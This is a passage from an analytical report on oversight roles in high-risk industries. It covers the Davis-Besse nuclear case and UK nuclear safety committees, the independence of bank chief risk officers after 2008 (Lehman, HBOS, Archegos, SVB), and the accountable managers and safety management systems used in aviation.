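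Veto power would probably have changed little here, since the reviewers mostly agreed with the managers they were reviewing. They also relied on those managers' staff for information. A few minutes of videotape would have contradicted the audit, and nobody needed special authority to ask for it. A veto might have mattered more in 1999, when the reviewers gave a correct warning that the managers were free to ignore.

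FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed management. The company's first root-cause report, sent to the regulator in April 2002, concentrated on the damage itself (Bergendahl 2002, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*). Its investigators also examined management and human performance to find out why staff had failed for years to identify the corrosion. In slides for the August meeting, FirstEnergy summarized its finding as "less than an adequate nuclear safety focus" and said management had established a focus on production.

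The task force's figures fit this explanation. Between 1991 and 2001, the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. The coordinator of the programme for controlling boric acid corrosion was also responsible for several other plant systems. Some engineers did not report problems because managers often told whoever found a problem to solve it. The task force did not study the effects of the cuts in detail, but such cuts could weaken a safety committee, which depends on other people to find and record problems.

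The NRC did little better. Its inspectors had known about symptoms of a leak for years. One of them learned of the deposits on the head in the spring of 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. The regional office was busy with plants it considered worse, and Davis-Besse had a reputation as a good performer. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the company and the wider industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks.

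The plant stayed shut for about two years. In 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million for violations connected with the damage (NRC, 2007). In 2006, the company agreed to pay a further $28 million in a deal with the Justice Department, and accepted that prosecutors could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. The NRC also reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations, and was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems until 2009.

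Myers said in 2002 that the company was considering bringing some board members to the plant during outages to see how programmes such as the boric acid inspections worked. He did not think many other companies did this. The proposal was modest, but it addressed the board's main weakness more directly than a new reporting line would have.

### Looser rules in the United States

By then, the NRC was letting operators move the rules on committees from their technical specifications to their quality assurance programmes. An operator can change such a programme without amending its licence, for example to alter a committee's membership. It still needs the NRC's approval to reduce its commitments.

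*EB 16-23*, a later bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, went further. It advised operators to remove the formal licensing requirement for the offsite committee and then scale the committee down in two later phases. The stated aim was efficient external oversight that gave an accurate picture of the plant. The proposal has some merit, since INPO and NRC inspectors also visit plants, and the Davis-Besse board had told managers only what they already knew. But a committee that the licence does not require is easier to cut when money is short. Davis-Besse disbanded its group of safety engineers during a decade of falling budgets.

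The regulator's own rules are also changing. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires a wholesale revision. One of the NRC's resulting proposals deals with three of the order's instructions, which are to limit when the regulator can demand changes to a reactor's design after construction has begun, to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and to extend the term of renewed licences. None of the three is about review committees, but if the NRC examines less, more will depend on the companies' internal reviewers.

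### Britain's licence condition 13

In Britain, Condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence still requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, revised in March 2026, explains how inspectors should judge the committee. It must have at least seven members. Five must attend each meeting, including at least one who is independent of the operator, and deputies should not count towards the five. The operator must give the regulator every member's qualifications, current posts and experience, and must remove anyone whose appointment the regulator does not accept.

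ONR considers committee members independent only if they receive no benefit from the operator beyond their fees for sitting on the committee. This excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff may count, but not as the only independent member. The operator still chooses the members and pays their fees, so the separation is incomplete, but the rule is stricter than anything in the American specifications described above.

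The committee has no power to block anything. ONR says operators should not ask it to agree, endorse or approve a proposal, because this could undermine its advisory role. Approving a change would also give members a stake in defending the decision, and managers could later point to the committee's signature.

The committee's advice has some force because the regulator hears about it. The operator must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. Managers can still overrule the committee, but they have to justify the decision to an organisation that can take action against them. ONR must also approve any change to the committee's terms of reference, so the operator cannot rewrite them to avoid this scrutiny. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which used to regulate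 nuclear sites, warned operators that failing to follow arrangements it had approved would be an offence.

Operators must report that they have rejected a committee's advice, but under ONR's guidance a comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence. A committee that wants to avoid a confrontation can therefore phrase a serious worry as a point for consideration, and managers have a reason to encourage this because they need not report rejecting it. The comment should still appear in the minutes that go to ONR, but somebody there has to read them and see why it matters.

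ONR also expects the committee to look beyond individual proposals and consider staffing, outsourcing, safety culture and whether the operator is measuring the right things. A committee with this remit at Davis-Besse would have had good reason to ask why the plant had lost almost half its engineers. ONR concedes, though, that an operator can comply with condition 13 without having an effective committee.

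The duty to report rejected advice would probably not have saved the vessel head, because the reviewers there gave managers little advice to reject. The safety engineers had doubts about postponing the openings but eventually agreed. If they had voiced those doubts in a British committee, the minutes would have included them, and the regulator would have received a copy within two weeks. But the NRC already knew about the leak and might still not have acted on the minutes.

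## Bank chief risk officers after the 2008 financial crisis

The reviewers at Davis-Besse mostly agreed with the managers whose work they were checking, but at some banks before the 2008 financial crisis, risk staff disagreed and managers overruled them. Regulators have since strengthened the chief risk officer's position, mainly by making the officer harder to dismiss and requiring direct access to the board, but they have not given the officer a right to stop the bank from taking a risk.

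### Lehman Brothers' risk limits

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, a court ordered an examination. *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas* described Lehman as having a large risk staff and sophisticated ways of measuring risk. Its main limit, which it called risk appetite, was the amount it could lose from market movements, defaults and sudden events while still making a minimum profit. Staff compared the bank's risk with this limit every day. Lehman assured its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances".

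In May 2007, Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in the property company Archstone, although it was already clear that the deal would take the bank over its risk limit. Until August, Lehman left a $2.3 billion part of the deal out of its risk calculation. Even so, it was over the limit by an average of $41 million in July, and by October the excess had grown to $670 million. Managers responded by raising the limit, which they did three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion.

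In late 2006, Lehman's managers also decided to disregard the limit on the size of single transactions because it had lost the bank profitable deals. By July 2007, the bank had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the limit. The bank's stress tests, which estimated how much it would lose in a crisis, omitted many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property. When staff added the missing assets as an experiment in 2008, the estimated loss rose from less than $4 billion to $9.4 billion in one scenario and $13.4 billion in another.

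The risk staff's position in Lehman's reporting structure was part of the problem. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that the risk staff reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although SEC rules required an independent risk function. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, one risk manager wrote in an email that the function had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm". According to press reports from before the bankruptcy, Lehman removed its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007 because she opposed its growing holdings of risky, hard-to-sell investments.

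Yet a better reporting line might not have saved Lehman, because its board and the SEC already knew a good deal about the risks it was taking. Managers had told the board more than once that the bank was taking more risk and had exceeded its firm-wide limit, though they left out details such as how long the breaches had lasted. The directors generally told the examiner that they would have liked to know more, but would not necessarily have acted on it. The SEC received figures every month. In October 2007, its staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit the bank had recently raised, and asked only whether the breach had been properly reported to Lehman's senior management.

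Valukas found no basis for suing Lehman's managers for exceeding the limits. Delaware law protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational, and the limits were internal guides that managers had always been free to exceed. The managers had also believed the deals would make money. A risk officer would have had no way to enforce the limits.

### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. He oversaw its executives' compliance with the regulator's rules and reported to the chief financial officer, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* (2009). In evidence to Parliament in 2009, Moore said he had told the board that the bank was going too fast and should slow down. He compared himself to someone in a rowing boat "trying to slow down an oil tanker" (quoted in StrategicRISK's *A senior risk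 officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*). He said the chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him. Reports differ on whether this was in late 2004 or in 2005. HBOS needed billions of pounds of government capital in October 2008, and Lloyds then took it over.

HBOS gave a different account, telling BBC News that Moore had lost his job in a restructuring and that his replacement was a banker with 20 years' experience who reported directly to the chief executive. This gave the post a higher formal standing than it had under Moore. Moore replied in The Herald that the regulator required banks to have someone in his role, so HBOS could not have made it redundant.

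The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator of British banks, had the accountancy firm KPMG assess the dismissal in 2005, according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* (2009). HBOS maintained that the investigation had found no merit in Moore's allegations. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which gave it a reason not to upset the bank's managers. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned after Moore's evidence became public.

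Outsiders cannot easily tell why Moore lost his job. According to Moore, Crosby told him he had lost the confidence of key executives and non-executives, but Crosby would not explain why. HBOS did not have to give the public a reason.

### How other firms managed

Some firms handled the early part of the crisis better than others. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared them. The group, made up of bank and securities regulators from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, had reviewed the firms in the autumn of 2007. According to the Hedge Fund Law Report's summary, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*, the more successful firms shared information more freely internally, valued their holdings more rigorously, and kept better control of their cash,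 capital and balance sheets. Their risk management was also informative and responded to events.

Most of these strengths concern what people in the firm knew. Lehman's problem was different, because its managers had the figures and ignored them. The comparison is also limited because it covered only 11 of the largest firms, as The CFO's *Stress test* pointed out. The regulators published the comparison six months before Lehman failed, so they could not yet know which firms would survive the worst of the crisis.

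### Access, dismissal and pay

In 2010, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and bank regulators agree international standards, published new principles for how banks should govern themselves. It revised them in 2015. The principles are not law, but national regulators draw on them. They recommend that a chief risk officer run no business line and have direct access to the board. Removing the officer should require the board's approval, and the bank should make the removal public and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

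If HBOS had followed such principles for Moore's post, it would have had to explain his departure to the FSA. He might still have lost his job, because non-executive directors would have had the deciding vote and, by his own account, they had lost confidence in him too.

The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) made some of these protections compulsory. Under article 76(5), a bank could not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its role as overseer of management. The head of risk had to have direct access to the board in that role when necessary, and risk staff had to be able to warn it about particular dangers without going through senior management. A small or simple bank could give the job to a senior person with other duties if there was no conflict of interest.

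The US Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. The chief risk officer must report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee's chair must not be a close relative of a company executive or have worked for the company in the previous three years. At least one committee member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

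The American rule also requires the chief risk officer's pay to be consistent with giving "an objective assessment" of the company's risks. This presumably rules out a bonus that depends mainly on trading profits, but the rule does not define suitable pay. It also does not restrict dismissal, so a chief executive could force out a chief risk officer without the board's approval and still comply, as long as the company appointed another.

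A second set of American standards fills this gap for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted these heightened standards after the crisis (OCC (2014)). They require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who must have unrestricted access to the board. No executive from a business line may oversee the risk staff, as one did at Lehman. The bank must also have a written process for breaches of risk limits, which sets out when and how staff inform colleagues and the regulator.

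Britain put more weight on personal responsibility. Its Senior Managers Regime, which followed the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, took effect in March 2016. A bank needs the regulators' approval before someone becomes its chief risk officer, and must write down what that person is responsible for. The regulators can fine or ban senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their area. The commission had wanted managers to have to prove that they took such steps. Parliament legislated for this but dropped the requirement before it took effect, so the regulators have to prove the failure.

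Regulatory recognition of a post does little by itself to protect its holder, since Moore's post already had it. Liability may do more, particularly because it also applies to a chief executive who overrules a warning. Its effect on risk officers is less certain, because an officer who expects an investigation has a reason to refuse a dangerous deal but also a reason to write a careful memo about it and let it proceed.

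### What a chief risk officer can veto

None of these rules gives the chief risk officer a general veto. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, the officer oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, monitors compliance with them, and reports problems to the risk committee. The officer is also responsible for promptly resolving weaknesses in risk management, but the rule gives the officer no special power to do this over other executives' objections.

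Banks can give risk staff narrower powers, such as rejecting a large loan or blocking a trade that would break a limit. A business manager who disagrees can usually appeal to a committee, and then to the chief executive or the board. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance allow a bank to give its head of risk a veto over decisions made below board level. The bank must define what the veto covers, how someone can appeal and how the board becomes involved.

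This kind of veto works best on decisions that are small compared with the bank. A risk officer could use it to refuse one of Lehman's oversized loans, subject to appeal, but not to stop the board from approving a strategy of rapid growth or raising the limits to allow it.

A risk officer who gains more control over deals may lose independence. Somebody asked the European Banking Authority (2022) about a chief risk officer who chaired the committee that decided on loans. The officer was personally liable for the decisions and had no procedure for escalating them to the chief executive. The questioner was concerned that this made the officer responsible for business decisions, and so less independent. In its reply, the authority cited article 76(5), which requires the risk function to be independent of operations but also to take an active part in all material risk management decisions.

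These two duties are easier to combine if the officer can refuse a loan but does not have to approve it. An officer who has approved a loan has a stake in believing the borrower will repay, and may be slow to recognise trouble later. Britain's nuclear regulator gives a similar reason for not asking safety committees to endorse proposals.

### Evidence on whether risk officers reduce risk

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Companies with higher scores before the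 crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it.

The researchers also measured tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. Tail risk reflects a risk officer's job more closely than average profit does, because a reckless bank can do very well in ordinary years.

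In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a higher return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no significant difference or were associated with worse results. However, the study measured returns to shareholders, not the danger a bank posed to its depositors or to other banks.

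*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, followed more than 150 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks increased their holdings of new and risky kinds of derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. The paper suggests two reasons. Many risk officers saw their job as helping the bank earn more from the risks it took while satisfying the regulator, and managers of trading desks may have felt less need to restrain themselves once somebody else was officially responsible for risk. The employee who walked away from the leaking pipe at the Chevron refinery in Richmond had similarly assumed that the head operator was responsible for the risk.

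Reverse causation could explain part of any of these results. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so that the officer gets credit for the board's caution. Conversely, a bank that plans to expand into complicated derivatives may first hire a risk officer because it expects to need one. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, such as a long tradition of prudence, but not the effect of a board becoming more cautious in the same year that it promoted its risk officer. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after an appointment, which establishes the order of events but not what the bank had been planning.

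The findings do not necessarily contradict each other, since the studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues asked what happened when a bank created the post, whereas the other two studies considered how much standing the risk officer had. An officer with a modest salary and no route to the board might reassure people without restraining risk-taking. The studies also measured different outcomes. Pernell and colleagues looked at derivatives, which a bank can use to reduce risk as well as to increase it, although they concentrated on kinds that had a bad reputation after the crisis.

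All three studies used data that ended in 2010 or earlier, before most of the reforms took effect. The studies would be harder to repeat now. The rules apply to nearly every large bank, so few comparable banks lack a chief risk officer with access to the board.

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on trades run by its chief investment office in London. That office had its own chief risk officer and risk staff. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told the Senate that the London operation had misinformed senior managers. A single loss is weak evidence of whether risk officers help on average, but this one suggests that a large bank's top risk officer depends heavily on what risk staff in each business report.

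### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had a similar problem in 2021. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, had used derivatives from several banks to bet heavily on the shares of a few companies. When those shares fell in March, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the firm's report that July. The lawyers found no fraud by the bank's staff, but they found that the danger had been obvious. Archegos had exceeded its limits by large amounts for long periods, and both the business that dealt with it and the risk staff who monitored that business knew. The bank was asking for too little collateral to cover a default. In the weeks before the collapse, staff tried to negotiate better terms, but Archegos repeatedly put off the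 conversation.

Credit Suisse had little to lose by being firm, as it earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020. Staff could have refused new trades or given Archegos a deadline for providing more collateral. Instead, they treated the limits as a reason to open a discussion with the client, with no end date. The breaches continued largely because nobody insisted on ending them, whereas senior managers at Lehman had deliberately chosen to exceed their limits.

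Credit Suisse's chief risk officer, Lara Warner, sat on the executive board, a standing that Lehman's risk function had lacked. According to the report, staff did not escalate the problem to the most senior executives until shortly before the default. Warner left the bank in April 2021. The reforms protect a risk officer who wants to confront the chief executive, but no such confrontation took place. The people who needed the confidence to say no worked several levels lower, and the rules on dismissal and board access did not cover them.

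### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. It had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve required its parent company to have a chief risk officer because of the company's size. But the officer gave up the role in April 2022, and the company did not have a new one until the end of December.

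The rule does not set a deadline for filling a vacancy or require the company to name a temporary replacement. The American rules for offshore drilling are stricter and require an operator to make clear at all times who holds ultimate work authority. A bank's risks usually build up over months, while a rig can explode within minutes of a bad decision, but interest rates still rose sharply during the eight-month vacancy.

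In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank. The review found that in April 2022, the bank's model showed that it had exceeded its limit on interest rate risk. Managers then changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. Lehman had also made a breach disappear without reducing the risk, but it did so by raising the limit.

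The vacancy probably made it easier to do this without an argument, but it does not fully explain the failure. The bank had exceeded its interest rate limits on and off since 2017, when it did have a chief risk officer. Executive pay was tied to short-term earnings and not to any measure of risk. Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management but had been slow to make the bank fix them. A new chief risk officer in the summer of 2022 would have needed support from the board or the supervisors to force the bank to sell bonds at a loss.

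### Narrower standards in the United States

American regulators have since decided that they supervise too much of banks' risk management. On 23 December 2025, the OCC approved a proposal to apply its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion (OCC (2025)). The standards would then cover eight banks instead of 38. Because some of the banks belong to the same group, the number of separate organisations covered would fall from 31 to five.

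In the proposal, the OCC (2025) called the standards extremely prescriptive and said they might be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. It expects other banks to design and maintain their own robust risk management, and to have more time for it once they no longer have to meet detailed requirements. The OCC would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky, but expects to use it only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether to abolish the standards altogether. As of 1 September 2026, the OCC (2026) list of final rules did not include the proposed change, although the agency had by then rescinded separate guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis.

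*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in August that the OCC and another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had finalized a related change directing their examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described this as a shift away from concerns about process and documentation.

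The regulators have a reasonable argument. The OCC's proposal quotes Jeremy Newell, who complained at a 2023 congressional hearing on bank failures that supervisors examined banks' procedures and committees but neglected their financial condition. The SEC made this mistake with Lehman. Its staff asked whether the bank had escalated the breach correctly, when the more important fact was that Lehman had taken far more risk than it had promised. Valukas thought Lehman's procedures for setting limits and reporting breaches were adequate.

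Besides paperwork, the heightened standards require the board to approve the removal and pay of the chief risk executive, which costs a bank very little. Under the proposal, a bank with $600 billion in assets would no longer have to meet this requirement. If the Federal Reserve's rule covers its parent company, the parent would still need a chief risk officer who reports to the board's risk committee, but the parent's chief executive could dismiss the officer without asking the committee first.

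## Accountable managers and safety management systems in aviation

Banking rules try to keep the chief risk officer apart from the executives who profit from taking risks. Aviation regulators instead require an airline to name one senior person, the accountable manager, who controls the money and answers for safety. The rules do not try to remove this person's conflict of interest, which is as strong as any other manager's, but they require the airline to have other people who look for hazards and check compliance.

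The main argument for this arrangement is that safety usually costs money and, unlike Chevron's pipe specialists at Richmond, an accountable manager controls the budget. The manager cannot blame someone else for withholding money and can ground aircraft without persuading a more powerful executive, but may also have the most to lose from grounding them.

### Control of money

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international standard for safety management, Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 19 requires airlines and certain other aviation organisations to identify an "accountable executive", who is accountable for having an effective safety management system, regardless of their other duties. ICAO cannot enforce this requirement, so countries write it into their own law.

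In the European Union, Regulation 965/2012 (ORO.GEN.210) requires the accountable manager to have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. The accountable manager is usually the chief executive. Under European guidance, a change of accountable manager needs the aviation regulator's prior approval, which lets the regulator object to a figurehead with no control over spending.

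The American version is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 5), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in *Safety Management Systems* (2024). Under the revised rule, the accountable executive must have final authority over the company's authorised operations and control the money and staff they require. The executive must also sign the safety policy, regularly review how safe the operations are, and order action if they are not safe enough.

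The executive appoints other managers to run the safety management system day to day on the executive's behalf, but "retains ultimate responsibility" for safety. A chief executive therefore cannot hire a safety director and then treat safety as someone else's problem. Pernell and colleagues suspected that some trading managers at banks had come to treat risk this way.

Part 5 is weaker than the European rules in that a company must identify its accountable executive but does not need the FAA to approve the choice. Part 5 also sets no personal penalty for an executive who neglects the role, unlike Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which does so for bankers.

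### The people around the accountable manager

A European airline must also nominate managers for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and the continuing airworthiness of its aircraft. These post-holders make sure their own departments follow the rules, and answer to the accountable manager. They also have schedules to keep, so the airline needs other people to check on them.

The safety manager collects reports of hazards, helps departments assess them and tells the accountable manager how well the safety management system is working. The safety manager advises, and the post-holders remain responsible for safety in their departments. The compliance monitoring manager organises audits to check whether the airline follows the regulations and its own procedures. Under European guidance, this manager should have direct access to the accountable manager and should not be one of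 the post-holders, and nobody should audit their own work. In a small airline, one person may be both safety manager and compliance monitoring manager.

This looks like the three lines model, except that the auditors report to the chief executive instead of the board. The structure works well for informing an accountable manager about a problem in the maintenance hangar, but it is much less useful if the accountable manager is the problem. Everyone in it works for that person, so only the board and the regulator can object.

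Part 5 requires the managers who run the safety management system to report regularly to the accountable executive. It also requires audits, but does not require the auditors to be independent of the work they examine. All but the smallest organisations must have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal.

### From a pilot's report to a decision

The FAA gives the example of an airline whose pilots notice that landings at a particular airport have become harder. Without a system for collecting pilots' reports, each pilot might blame the difficulty on a bad day.

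Suppose a new hangar beside the runway causes gusts just before touchdown. One pilot reports a rough landing. The safety manager's staff search for similar reports, check the flight data and find four other rough landings in the same month, all with the wind from the same side. They conclude that a gust could push an aircraft off the runway.

They then rate the risk by combining how likely the accident is with how bad it would be. Companies often use a matrix for this. Part 5 does not prescribe one, but a simple version could look like this:

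| Likelihood | Minor damage | Serious injury | Loss of an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Very unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |

In this example, a department head may accept a low risk, only the accountable manager may accept a medium one, and the airline must not operate with a high one. The staff judge that losing an aircraft is possible, so the risk is high. The head of flight operations proposes that pilots divert to another airport when the wind from that side exceeds a set limit. Before introducing the limit, the airline must assess whether it would make the risk acceptable. The staff think it would make an accident very unlikely, which would reduce the risk to medium. The accountable manager must now decide whether to accept the remaining risk and pay for the diversions, or to stop flying there.

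The airline must also notify the airport, which may be able to do something about the gusts or at least warn other airlines. The safety staff then keep watching the reports and flight data. If rough landings continue, the limit is not working and the assessment starts again.

The weak point is the change in rating from "possible" to "very unlikely", which determines whether the flights continue. The airline has only five landings as evidence, and a manager who dislikes paying for diversions can argue that the first rating was too pessimistic. Silicon Valley Bank similarly reduced its measured interest rate risk by changing an assumption. The company also draws up the risk matrix and decides who may accept which risks. With a written record, the regulator can at least see who made the judgment and on what evidence.

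### The 2024 American rule

The FAA has required airlines to have safety management systems since 2015, and all of them had one by 2018. The 2024 rule extended the requirement to charter, commuter and sightseeing operators, and to manufacturers, including Boeing, that both hold the approved design of an aircraft, engine or propeller and produce it. Congress had ordered the FAA in 2020 to include manufacturers, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to AIN (2025), manufacturers also pushed for the mandate while facing other proposals that could have substantially changed how the FAA certifies aircraft.

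The rule took effect on 28 May 2024. Airlines had a year to update their existing systems. Manufacturers had until 28 November 2024 to submit a plan for the FAA's approval, and must have a working system by 28 May 2027. Charter, commuter and sightseeing operators must have a working system and send the FAA a declaration of compliance by the same date. The FAA had proposed giving these operators two years, but allowed three after they objected.

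To justify the rule, the FAA looked at 248 accidents involving charter, commuter and sightseeing operators between 2015 and 2019, which killed 137 people. It judged in hindsight that a safety management system could have mitigated 39 of them, all of which caused deaths or serious injuries. One commenter objected that the accident descriptions did not show that a system would have helped operators with only one pilot. The FAA estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards that operators find through the systems, and did not quantify the benefits.

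The FAA exempted some one-pilot businesses from parts of its safety management system rule, such as confidential reporting and appointing safety managers. A pilot who does everything is both the accountable executive and the only person who could report a hazard, so there is no independent check. The FAA still requires these pilots to assess risks.

Many operators do not seem ready for the deadline. *Not Just a Date on the Calendar* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that roughly 1,848 charter and commuter operators must comply, along with several hundred sightseeing companies. In April 2026, a commuter airline described itself as one of only nine to have confirmed a working safety management system (Gollan, *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system*, 2026). *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (Business Jet Traveler, 2026) found in August that most operators had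 not yet said they would meet the deadline.

Some operators may be further along than this suggests. In a helicopter industry association's survey of 77 respondents, just under half said they already complied, and about a quarter had barely begun or not started (Hill (2026), in *VAI survey*). Companies that are proud of their progress may be more likely to answer a survey, but operators also have a reason to delay the declaration. A guest on Aviation Week's *Sizing SMS For Business Aviation* pointed out that the FAA could inspect an operator's system the day after receiving its declaration, and recommended submitting the declaration at the end of the process.

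The FAA does not approve an operator's safety management system before the operator declares compliance, and AIN reported doubts that the agency's already strained staff could keep up with about 2,500 more organisations. Some declarations could therefore go unchecked for a long time.

### Nimrod and the British duty holders

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine how the armed forces and their contractors had judged the aircraft safe to fly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his terms of reference, which included the safety case compiled in 2005, a document setting out the argument and evidence that the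 aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave's report of October 2009 was scathing about this safety case. The people who produced it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, treated fuel leaks as improbable although Nimrods often leaked, and left many other hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave thought they had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had worked for years on a process that should have found the fault but instead reassured them that the aircraft was safe.

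He also found that responsibility for airworthiness had become so scattered that it was hard to say who held it. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). One was for a single regulator covering all three services and the department that buys their equipment, which became the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* (MAA External Audit Panel) records that he wanted the regulator to report directly to a senior civil servant at the ministry.

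The other main change was a chain of duty holders, named officers who are personally responsible in law for the safety of the flying under their command. The chain typically runs from the commander of an air base to a more senior officer and then to the head of the service. Duty holders must keep the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot, they must stop the flying or refer the risk to the next duty holder up the chain.

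Unlike an accountable manager, a base commander cannot just pay for new fuel seals. The military version of the role therefore lets the commander refer the problem to someone with more money and authority, who then becomes accountable for it. This makes it harder for senior officers to cut a maintenance budget and leave a junior officer responsible for the resulting risk. Personal liability also gives commanders a reason to refer risks upward even when their superiors would prefer not to know. But it could encourage them to refer too many risks, or to ground aircraft to protect themselves.

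The armed forces have stopped flying despite the disruption it caused. In April 2014, the RAF paused all flying in its air cadets' gliders because of doubts about their airworthiness, and most of the fleet stayed on the ground for at least two years. Many teenagers missed the chance to fly, but no military operation depended on the gliders. Grounding a surveillance aircraft that troops in combat rely on would be a harder test, because grounding it could also lead to deaths.

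### Evidence on whether safety management systems work

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, commissioned a review of research on safety management systems. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) started with 2,009 articles and found only 37 relevant. Of these, 23 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries and 14 with rare, catastrophic accidents. Three were about aviation.

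The results for workplace injuries were mostly encouraging. In one Italian study of manufacturing, companies with a safety management system had about 7 accidents a year, compared with 15 at companies without one. But careful companies are probably more likely to adopt such a system. Only one of the 37 articles reported a randomised trial, and it measured improvements in companies' safety programmes, not in accidents.

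Fewer injuries at work do not necessarily mean fewer disasters. An American study in the review found only a weak connection between everyday injury rates and major accidents across several industries. In a European study of hazardous sites, scores from a standard audit of safety management did not predict either injuries or leaks of dangerous material. The audit result is particularly awkward for regulators, because they also have to judge a safety management system by inspecting it.

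The aviation studies do not establish whether safety management systems reduce accidents. One surveyed Australian maintenance workers about the causes of their errors, and another explored which parts of a safety management system most influenced the others at Taiwanese airlines. Neither compared the accident rates of airlines with and without such a system. Crashes are so rare that this comparison would need data from many airlines over many years.

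Thomas nevertheless concluded that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, which seems too strong a conclusion for catastrophic accidents. He also repeated the old point that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. Some parts of a safety management system are similarly hard to dispute, since a company that never investigates its accidents will struggle to prevent the next one. The comparison is less convincing for the system as a whole, because an airline adds it to pilot training, maintenance rules and inspections that already prevent most crashes. Its benefit is therefore less obvious than a parachute's. Thomas also warned that an ever-growing list of components could take time away from the ones that matter.

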